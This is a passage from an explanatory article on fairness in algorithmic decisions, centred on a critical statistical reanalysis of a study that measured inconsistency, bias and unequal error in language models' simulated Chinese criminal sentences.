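Errors fell for every group, but the gaps between groups did not all narrow. In the census data, the simple ensemble reduced the gap between the sexes from 6.3 to 4.1 points. In the mortgage data, the two-stage ensemble increased the gap from 0.7 to 2.2 points because it helped Hispanic applicants less. The COMPAS gaps changed by less than their margin of variation.

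Cooper and colleagues concluded that most standard test datasets are close to fair once an analyst accounts for arbitrariness, even without methods designed to improve fairness. Error rates for each group varied widely between individual classifiers trained on the same data, so a study that trained only a few could easily have reported a gap between groups that came from chance. This is a good reason to distrust such studies, but it does not overturn ProPublica's figures, which came from real COMPAS scores, not retrained classifiers.

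The table also leaves out the hardest cases. In the census data, the simple ensemble was wrong for 8% of the people it made predictions for, but it would have been wrong for nearly 40% of those it set aside. It also set aside men more often than women. Whoever handles those cases may be no more accurate or fair than the ensemble would have been.

### Later tests of ensembles

Later studies of larger neural networks disagree about who gains from ensembles. According to *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), the groups with the lowest accuracy gain most, and keep gaining after average accuracy has levelled off. In most of that work, however, the "groups" were types of object that the networks classified badly, not groups of people.

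In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) used age, sex and race instead. They combined networks into ensembles of ten for 15 tasks involving faces and medical images. When the task was to predict whether someone in a photograph was at least 40, the ensemble was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a single network, but the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions also grew by 2.2 points. In some other tasks a gap narrowed. For example, when the task was to predict sex, the gap in true positive rate between age groups fell by 0.7 points.

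An ensemble helps a group only if its networks make different mistakes about that group. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Every input in one artificial group showed the same picture twice, while every input in the other showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment. The networks disagreed more about the inputs with two different pictures, and the ensemble improved accuracy mainly for that group. The gap between groups will therefore widen if the networks disagree more about the group that already has fewer errors. The researchers could reverse this widening by giving each group its own cut-off, without losing the gain in accuracy.

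Abstaining has a similar weakness, because it removes only errors the model is unsure about. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and abstains on the 20 men and 20 women it is least sure about. If those include 9 of the 10 errors about men but only 4 of the 20 about women, accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 90% to 99% for men and stays at 80% for women. The gap grows from 10 to 19 points.

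*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode" because average accuracy usually rises. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that a model's uncertainty is often greatest for under-represented groups, so they may face more abstentions. An abstention can be a burden if it means a longer wait for a loan. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that adjusts an existing classifier to meet limits on both unfairness and abstention. In the paper's tests, a moderate number of abstentions was enough to avoid the loss of accuracy that usually comes from making decisions fairer.

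Efforts to reduce bias can make decisions less consistent. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) warns that models adjusted for fairness may perform equally well overall while giving the same person very different scores. It recommends averaging the models, and proves that two such averages become more likely to agree about a person as more models are averaged.

### Is inconsistency unfair if it favours no group?

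Model A in the loan example refuses a creditworthy applicant in one run out of five, whatever the applicant's sex. One argument that this is unfair goes as follows:

1. Like cases should be treated alike.
2. Two applicants with identical files are like cases.
3. A model with rerun disagreement will sometimes approve one of them and refuse the other.
4. So the model treats them unfairly, even if it favours no group.

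The claim about identical files holds if the files contain everything relevant, and the claim about the model follows from the definition of rerun disagreement. The dispute is over whether treating people alike means giving them the same decision or the same chance.

Lotteries are a counterexample to requiring the same decision for people with equal claims. If two patients have an equal need for one donated kidney, many people would call a coin toss fair, even though it gives them different outcomes. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends such lotteries with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. He argues that everyone with a claim to a scarce good deserves some recognition of that claim. A chance of getting the good provides that recognition even to those who end up with nothing, whereas a fixed cut-off gives someone just below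 it no chance.

A defender of the argument can reply that most decisions, unlike the one about the kidney, do not ration something scarce. A court does not have a limited stock of short sentences, and a lender with enough money can approve every good loan. The defender can also reply that the organisers of a lottery choose the chances to match people's claims, while a creditworthy applicant's 80% chance under Model A is a by-product of the model's training and temperature. This second reply is weaker, because a lender could choose the chances deliberately and publish them.

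People also object to inconsistent decisions partly because some of them are wrong. Refusing a creditworthy applicant is a mistake however other applicants are treated, and a model that refused that applicant every time would be more consistent and do more harm. When a model makes different decisions on the same file, at least one must be wrong if the case has a right answer. But if reasonable judges could decide either way, there may be no error, and the only objection is to the difference in treatment.

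### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give a precise version of equal chances. Someone first defines a distance between any two applicants, from 0 for people who are identical for the purpose of the decision to 1 for people who are completely different. For a yes/no decision, the rule is then:

difference in approval probability ≤ distance between the applicants

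Rerun disagreement does not break this rule, because identical files get identical probabilities, but making decisions more consistent can. Suppose the two applicants in the temperature example are 0.15 apart. Their chances differ by 0.10 at temperature 1, which the rule allows, but by 1 at temperature 0, which is over the limit. Any perfectly consistent yes/no decision method has this problem if applicants form a continuous range, because somewhere it must approve one person and refuse another who is almost the same.

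Dwork and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives any further processing of a single output, such as turning one sampled rating into a yes or a no. Their proof doesn't cover majority voting, because a vote combines several outputs. The 11-run vote widened the difference between the same two applicants from 0.10 to 0.27, which breaks the rule.

The rule alone is not enough, because a coin toss for every applicant satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the probabilities that serve the decision-maker best within its limits. Someone also has to define the distance, which Dwork and colleagues regard as one of the hardest parts of their approach. They argue that the definition should be public.

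A person may also object to a worse outcome even if everyone had the same chance of it. If one defendant gets ten years and another gets five for the same conduct, the first can object that nothing about the two cases explains the difference. Pointing out that both had the same chance of five years does not answer the objection, because a sentence is supposed to reflect what the person did. The argument that like cases should be treated alike is therefore strongest in criminal punishment and weakest for scarce goods to which people have equal claims.

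### One arbitrary rule everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose 2022 article Cooper and colleagues cite, doubt that an isolated arbitrary decision by a private lender or employer wrongs anyone. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they use it for decisions that do not serve the decision-maker's own aims. A rejected borrower who objected to such a decision would have to claim that the lender owed them a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently, which would be a strange duty to owe someone else. Refusing someone because of their race is wrong for a different reason, and can be wrong even when it is profitable. Creel and Hellman allow exceptions where people have other rights, such as a right to rely on criteria that an employer has announced.

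They worry more about one rule that many organisations share. If every lender uses the same model, a person it misjudges cannot get a loan from any of them. Consistency makes this worse. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 40% chance of approving a creditworthy applicant, and ten lenders each run it independently. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At temperature 0, all ten refuse every time.

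Randomness also makes it easier for borrowers who are likely to default to get loans. Such a borrower with only a 20% chance of approval at each of the ten lenders has an 89% chance of getting a loan from at least one. Lenders could also avoid excluding the same people everywhere by using different models or criteria, without leaving any decision to chance.

Each lender can be consistent even if decisions vary randomly between lenders. A lender could make one random draw for each file, store the decision and return it whenever the same file comes back. Applicants could not then get approved by resubmitting the same file, but those refused by one lender could still be approved by another. This would help defendants much less, because they cannot apply to another sentencing court.

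## The sentencing study that measured all three

Hu and colleagues measured inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy in one set of criminal sentences. Across models, they found that bias was lower in the more inconsistent models and higher in the more accurate ones. If these correlations were causal, making a sentencing model more consistent or more accurate would also make it more biased. The study's appendix gives enough detail to check both correlations.

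### One judgment in 161 versions

The cases come from LEEC, a dataset of 15,919 Chinese court documents in which legal experts had labeled facts about the defendant, the crime and the trial. The researchers drew 1,100 judgments and chose 65 labels that should not affect a sentence. Twenty-five of the labels concern the crime and the people involved in it, such as the defendant's sex or the victim's wealth. The other 40 concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, and the researchers made one version of each judgment for each value, for a total of 177,100 files.

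Every version states its label in a short added sentence, such as "Defendant is female." Some of these sentences contradict the rest of the file. For example, one might place a crime in a city when the file describes it in a village. In those cases the prompt included an instruction to treat the added sentence as true. Real judges get no such instruction, and it may have drawn the model's attention to the label.

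The model was also instructed to act as a judge of Chinese law and return the prison term in months, without explanation. The prompt included the legal maximum of 15 years for one crime and 25 years for several.

The 16 models date from January 2024 to January 2025 and include Gemini Flash 1.5, Qwen2.5 72B and Phi 4. All are far less capable than the models of late 2026, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest. The researchers tested 15 models at temperature 0 and 13 at temperature 1, including 12 at both.

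### How the study calculates each measure

Hu and colleagues define inconsistency as a weighted flip rate. For each label, they find the share of judgments whose sentence changes when the label changes. They then average these shares, weighting each label by the number of judgments it applies to. If a label with 1,100 usable judgments has a flip rate of 10% and another with 500 has a flip rate of 26%, the weighted average is (110 + 130) ÷ 1,600, or 15%. Every change counts equally, whether the sentence moves from 36 months to 37 or from 36 to 120.

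The paper does not report how often answers differed when the same query was rerun, although Hu and colleagues ran each query three times in a pilot. Without that figure for comparison, readers cannot tell from these rates how much of the inconsistency comes from the labels.

For bias, they fit a separate regression for each label:

ln(sentence + 1) = intercept for the judgment + α × label + error

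A few sentences are very long, and taking the logarithm keeps them from dominating the result. It also lets α be read as an approximate percentage change, so a value of 0.05 means that the label lengthens sentences by about 5%. The added 1 allows for sentences of zero months, since zero has no logarithm. The study clusters standard errors by judgment.

For imbalanced inaccuracy, the outcome is the size of the error in months:

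|model's sentence − judge's sentence| = intercept for the judgment + α × label + error

The main regressions include only fixed prison terms, so a case drops out if a label changes the model's sentence from 15 years to life imprisonment. To check whether this matters, the researchers counted life imprisonment and suspended death sentences as 400 months and immediate execution as 600. They also changed how they calculated the standard errors, and separately left out cases filed before 2014, when Chinese courts published judgments less systematically. None of this made much difference. Phi 4 had 39 biased labels in the main analysis and between 36 and 39 in the checks. However, every check reused the same model answers, so they don't show whether a second run would give the same result.

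### The same models at two temperatures

These are the results for five of the 12 models that the researchers tested at both temperatures. A label counts as biased if its p-value is below 0.1, and the same threshold applies to unequal error.

| Model | Flip rate, temperature 0 → 1 | Biased labels, of 65 | Labels with unequal error, of 65 | Mean error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17.3% → 76.5% | 39 → 12 | 25 → 8 | 48 → 51 |
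| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% → 59.5% | 30 → 12 | 29 → 7 | 62 → 59 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13.4% → 27.8% | 30 → 20 | 35 → 23 | 56 → 56 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55.1% → 74.0% | 22 → 13 | 9 → 10 | 46 → 49 |
| LFM 40B | 58.8% → 78.6% | 12 → 13 | 15 → 10 | 111 → 97 |

At temperature 1, the average flip rate across all 12 models was 68%, up from 23% at temperature 0. The average number of biased labels fell from 26 to 15, and the average number with unequal error fell from 23 to 12. The average error hardly changed, going from 65 months to 64. The judgments and labels were the same at both temperatures, so most of the rise in flip rates is probably ordinary disagreement between reruns.

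Some of the paper's figures disagree. The flip rates at temperature 0 average 20.6% over the 15 models, but the text gives around 18%. The average without DeepSeek R1 32B is 18.2%, so the researchers may have added that model after writing the sentence. For temperature 1, a second table in the appendix lists 14 biased labels for Phi 4 instead of 12, and 22 for DeepSeek R1 32B instead of 13. The 22 matches that model's count at temperature 0. These differences do not change the general pattern.

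Hu and colleagues found more bias for labels that describe people than for other labels. They also report slightly more bias for procedure than for substance. On average, 40% of the procedure labels and 39% of the substance labels were biased at temperature 0.

Court level was one of the most biased labels. Glm 4's sentences were about 7% longer when the file named a high court instead of a primary court. Higher courts tend to hear more serious cases, so a model could have learned to associate them with long sentences. That association is misleading here because the facts of the crime stay the same.

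### Could chance produce so many biased labels?

With a threshold of 0.1, one test in ten will be significant even if no label has any effect. Hu and colleagues therefore ask whether a model has more significant results than chance would produce. One value of each label serves as the reference, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 values to test. If the tests are independent and no label matters, the probability of at least k significant results is:

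sum, for j from k to 96, of C(96, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁶⁻ʲ

Here C(96, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of 96. Chance alone would produce 9.6 significant results on average. It would produce at least 12 in 25% of cases and at least 16 in only 2.9%. The researchers repeat the calculation with a threshold of 0.05. At temperature 0, 14 of the 15 models, all except LFM 40B, had significantly more biased values than chance would produce.

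This test uses the number of significant values, while the results table counts biased labels. DeepSeek R1 32B, for example, had 25 significant values at temperature 0, which belong to 22 labels. About nine of the 65 labels would be significant by chance alone, since a label with several values has several chances to produce a significant result. Phi 4 had 39 biased labels at temperature 0, far more than chance would produce, and 12 at temperature 1, only slightly more.

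The assumption that the tests are independent is doubtful for two reasons. First, values of the same label are compared with the same reference value. Mistral Small 3 gave longer sentences when the judge was Muslim, Buddhist or Christian than when the judge was an atheist, which could reflect three separate effects or one oddity in the atheist version. Second, the same phrase appears in several labels. The files describe the defendant, victim, defence lawyer, prosecutor or judge as having either no savings or a million yuan, so a model that reacts to the words "no savings" could show bias on up to five labels for that reason alone.

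Even slight dependence between the tests makes a large count of significant results less surprising. The count has a standard deviation of 2.9 if the tests are independent, but a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of every pair of tests would raise that to 7.0. A count of 16 would then be less than one standard deviation above the expected 9.6, instead of more than two.

This weakens the results at temperature 1, where many models are close to the threshold, but does not undermine the general finding of bias at temperature 0. At least eight of Glm 4's label values have p-values below 0.0005, low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 96 tests. That correction does not require the tests to be independent.

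The researchers apply the same test to the models as a group, treating each model as a separate trial. But 12 of the 15 models form six pairs, each from one developer, and DeepSeek R1 32B is built on a Qwen model. A count of 14 out of 15 is still very unlikely to be chance, but the 14 results are not fully independent.

The evidence for unequal error is less uniform. The text reports a significant result for 14 of the 15 models at temperature 0, but the p-values for LFM 40B are 0.054 and 0.108, depending on the threshold for individual labels, so only 13 models have a significant result at the usual 0.05 level. At temperature 1, the result is significant with both thresholds for only five of 13 models.

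### Does inconsistency reduce bias?

Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that "increased inconsistency correlates with reduced biases". The evidence is a correlation across the 15 models at temperature 0 (p = 0.013) and a drop in biased labels when the temperature rises. Both rely on the number of significant labels, which reflects how easily the study can detect an effect as well as the size of the effect.

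Suppose a label lengthens sentences by 3%, or 0.03 on the logarithmic scale, and a model's answers to the same file have a standard deviation of 0.2 on that scale. The difference between one run with the label and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28. Averaging over 1,100 judgments gives a standard error of 0.0085, so the effect is 3.5 standard errors from zero. If a second model's answers vary four times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same effect is 0.9 standard errors from zero. At a significance threshold of 0.1, the study would detect about 97% of such effects in the first model and 23% in the second. Thirty labels with identical effects would therefore produce about 29 significant results in the first model and 7 in the second.

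A standard deviation of 0.8 is extreme, since a typical answer would be more than double or less than half the usual sentence. But Phi 4's count could fall with less variation than that. If the size of the change when its sentence changes is about the same at both temperatures, the increase in its flip rate from 17.3% to 76.5% would multiply the standard error by √(76.5 ÷ 17.3), or 2.1. A label whose estimated effect was 3 standard errors from zero at temperature 0 would then be 1.4 from zero at temperature 1, below the 1.64 needed for significance.

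Random variation could have increased a lot even though the mean error stayed steady, because absolute error can fail to reflect such variation when nearly all of a model's sentences are too long.

A higher temperature could also change the size of the bias, as it can with yes/no decisions. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the coefficients and their margins of error at the two temperatures. They map the coefficients at both temperatures in their appendix, but when they analyze the effect of temperature, they compare only the number of significant labels.

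The correlation between models has another weakness. The figures below are new calculations from the study's published results at temperature 0, but the p-values are those Hu and colleagues report for all 15 models.

| Pair of measures | Reported p-value | All 15 models | Without LFM 40B | Without LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate and number of biased labels | 0.013 | −0.62 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
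| Mean error and number of biased labels | 0.004 | −0.70 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Number of biased labels and number with unequal error | 0.018 | +0.60 | +0.56 | +0.51 |

The two models left out have flip rates of 55% and 59%, while none of the other 13 exceeds 22%. Among those 13, the correlation between inconsistency and bias is −0.24, which could easily be due to chance. The published correlation therefore depends mostly on two very inconsistent models, in which real biases would be hardest to detect.

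The correlation at temperature 1 is just as fragile. It is −0.65 across the 13 models but +0.36 without the two Gemini models, which are by far the most consistent at that temperature.

Hu and colleagues recognise the problem. In discussing the correlation, they suggest that "greater randomness in LLM outputs may obscure underlying biases", and they interpret the effect of temperature the same way. In their conclusion, however, they write that more randomness "may reduce bias". If randomness only hides a bias, defendants in a group that gets sentences 3% longer at temperature 0 still get them at temperature 1, and each defendant also faces a less predictable sentence.

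### Are more accurate models more biased?

Hu and colleagues suggest that models learning to predict judges' sentences also learn the judges' prejudices. Across the 15 models, those with smaller errors had more biased labels.

LFM 40B strongly influences this correlation too. Its sentences were off by an average of 111 months, by far the largest error, and it had the fewest biased labels. Without it, the correlation weakens from −0.70 to −0.42 and is no longer significant. But leaving out only this model is misleading, because DeepSeek R1 32B is nearly as inconsistent and has the smallest error. If random variation hid some of DeepSeek's biases too, including that model makes the link between accuracy and bias look weaker than it is. Without both models, the correlation is −0.65 (p ≈ 0.02).

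Among the remaining 13 models, the correlation depends heavily on Phi 4, which has the smallest error and the most biased labels. Leaving it out as well weakens the correlation to −0.46, which is not significant with 12 models. The link between accuracy and bias is plausible but uncertain, though better supported than the link between inconsistency and bias.

A correlation between models would not show that making a given model more accurate makes it more biased, because more accurate models may also differ in size, training data and other ways. The comparison of temperatures shows that the number of biased labels can fall by over 40% while the average error stays almost the same. A better test would compare the size of the biases with accuracy, after allowing for the random variation in each estimate.

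The explanation that models copy judges also fits many of the labels poorly. Only 13 came from LEEC, and the researchers added others, such as the parties' sexual orientation and the judge's wealth, because Chinese judgments rarely mention them. LFM 7B gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings than when the judge had a million yuan. It is unlikely to have learned this from court records that don't mention what judges own. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some biases must have other origins.

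The study found that the models' biases tended to match those in earlier research on real courts, where the two could be compared. For example, it reports that models with a significant gender effect generally treated women more leniently. The coefficients in its appendix are less uniform. Glm 4 and Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences 3% to 4% shorter than men's, but at least five other models, including Gemini Flash 1.5, gave women sentences 6% to 11% longer. The same five models gave ethnic-minority defendants sentences 9% to 13% shorter than Han Chinese defendants.

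The other example is household registration, the official record of where a Chinese citizen belongs. Earlier research found that courts punished rural migrants more severely than urban residents. The study's label draws a slightly different distinction, between people registered locally and people registered in another province. Glm 4 gave those registered in another province sentences 1% longer, while Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 3 gave them sentences about 2% shorter. To test whether accurate models copy judges, researchers could use only the LEEC labels and check whether each bias runs in the same direction as in the real sentences.

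### Do bias and unequal error measure different things here?

The correlation between bias and unequal error holds up best when the unusual models are left out. But it may reflect how the study calculates the two measures more than how the models behave, because a label that lengthens already excessive sentences also increases the error.

Many of the models' sentences seem to have been much too long. The mean percentage error ranges from 122% for DeepSeek R1 32B to 555% for LFM 40B, so every model must have given some sentences more than twice as long as the judge's.

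The results for individual labels fit this explanation. At temperature 0, Glm 4 had significantly unequal error for 25 label values, and 23 of them also had a significant bias. In at least 20 of those 23, the two effects had the same sign. For example, when the defendant had no savings, Glm 4's sentences were about 5% shorter and 3 months closer to the judge's. When the file named a high court, they were 7% longer and almost 4 months further from the judge's. Most of the model's unequal error therefore seems to reflect its directional bias.

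The appendix's list of unequal errors for Mistral Small 3 repeats the coefficients from its list of biases, apparently by mistake, so the question can't be settled for this model from the published details. Leaving the model out only lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.58.

### What the researchers conclude

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' unfairness is severe and that auditors should measure more than bias. Their evidence supports the finding that irrelevant facts change the sentences these models give. Some effects are large, and many are far too strong to be chance. By testing 65 labels, they also found problems that an audit of only sex and race would have missed, such as the effect of the court's level.

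The researchers found no significant link between fairness and a model's release date, size or country of origin. But with 15 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.51 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Larger models seemed somewhat more inconsistent (p = 0.084), a result the researchers call suggestive but inconclusive.

The researchers list several limits of their study. The judgments come from one legal system, and most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering. The one reasoning model in the main analysis, DeepSeek R1 32B, was not clearly fairer than the rest. The researchers also did not test whether letting a model explain its decision, or look up relevant law, would reduce the bias.

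### A toolkit for repeating the study

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) turned the method into *JustEva*, open-source software that requires no programming. The user enters a model's name, address and temperature, and the software sends the case files to the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It then runs the regressions in Stata, a commercial statistics program, and displays the three measures in charts and tables. Users can also add labels or upload answers they have already collected.

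Xue and colleagues demonstrate the software on Glm 4, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5. The flip rates, to three decimal places, and the numbers of biased labels are identical to those in the original study. Fresh runs would probably have differed slightly, so the demonstration appears to reuse the original answers rather than independently replicate the study. The software also uses the original formulas, including the flip rate without a rerun baseline.

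No one appears to have published a replication of the full study or rerun it on newer models. The closest later work covers only parts of it. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 300 criminal-justice cases from ProPublica's COMPAS records and gave them to GPT-5.2. For every kind of change they tested, decisions flipped more often in these cases than in their invented criminal cases. But the figures for the invented cases combine 11 models, so the difference may come from GPT-5.2 and not from the use of real records. They compared only how often decisions flipped, not errors.

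*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tests models for two biases known from human psychology. The halo effect is the tendency to judge everything else about a person more favourably because of one good quality, such as a prestigious job. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. Compared with people, the models showed a smaller halo effect but a larger virtuous victim effect. Results differed considerably between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. The paper concludes that these problems limit immediate use of the models to assist judges.

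Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) review the testing of language models for legal use more broadly in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*. They argue that a model can reach the right result by sound reasoning and still be unfit for a court if it discriminates or gives unreliable answers. Several of them also worked on the sentencing study, so the review is not an independent assessment of it.

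Anyone who reruns the study could supply the missing baseline by sending all 161 versions of each of the 110 judgments a second time. This would take only 17,710 calls, a tenth of the original number, and would give the rerun disagreement under every label. The comparison between temperatures would be harder to repeat, because several current models no longer let users choose the temperature.
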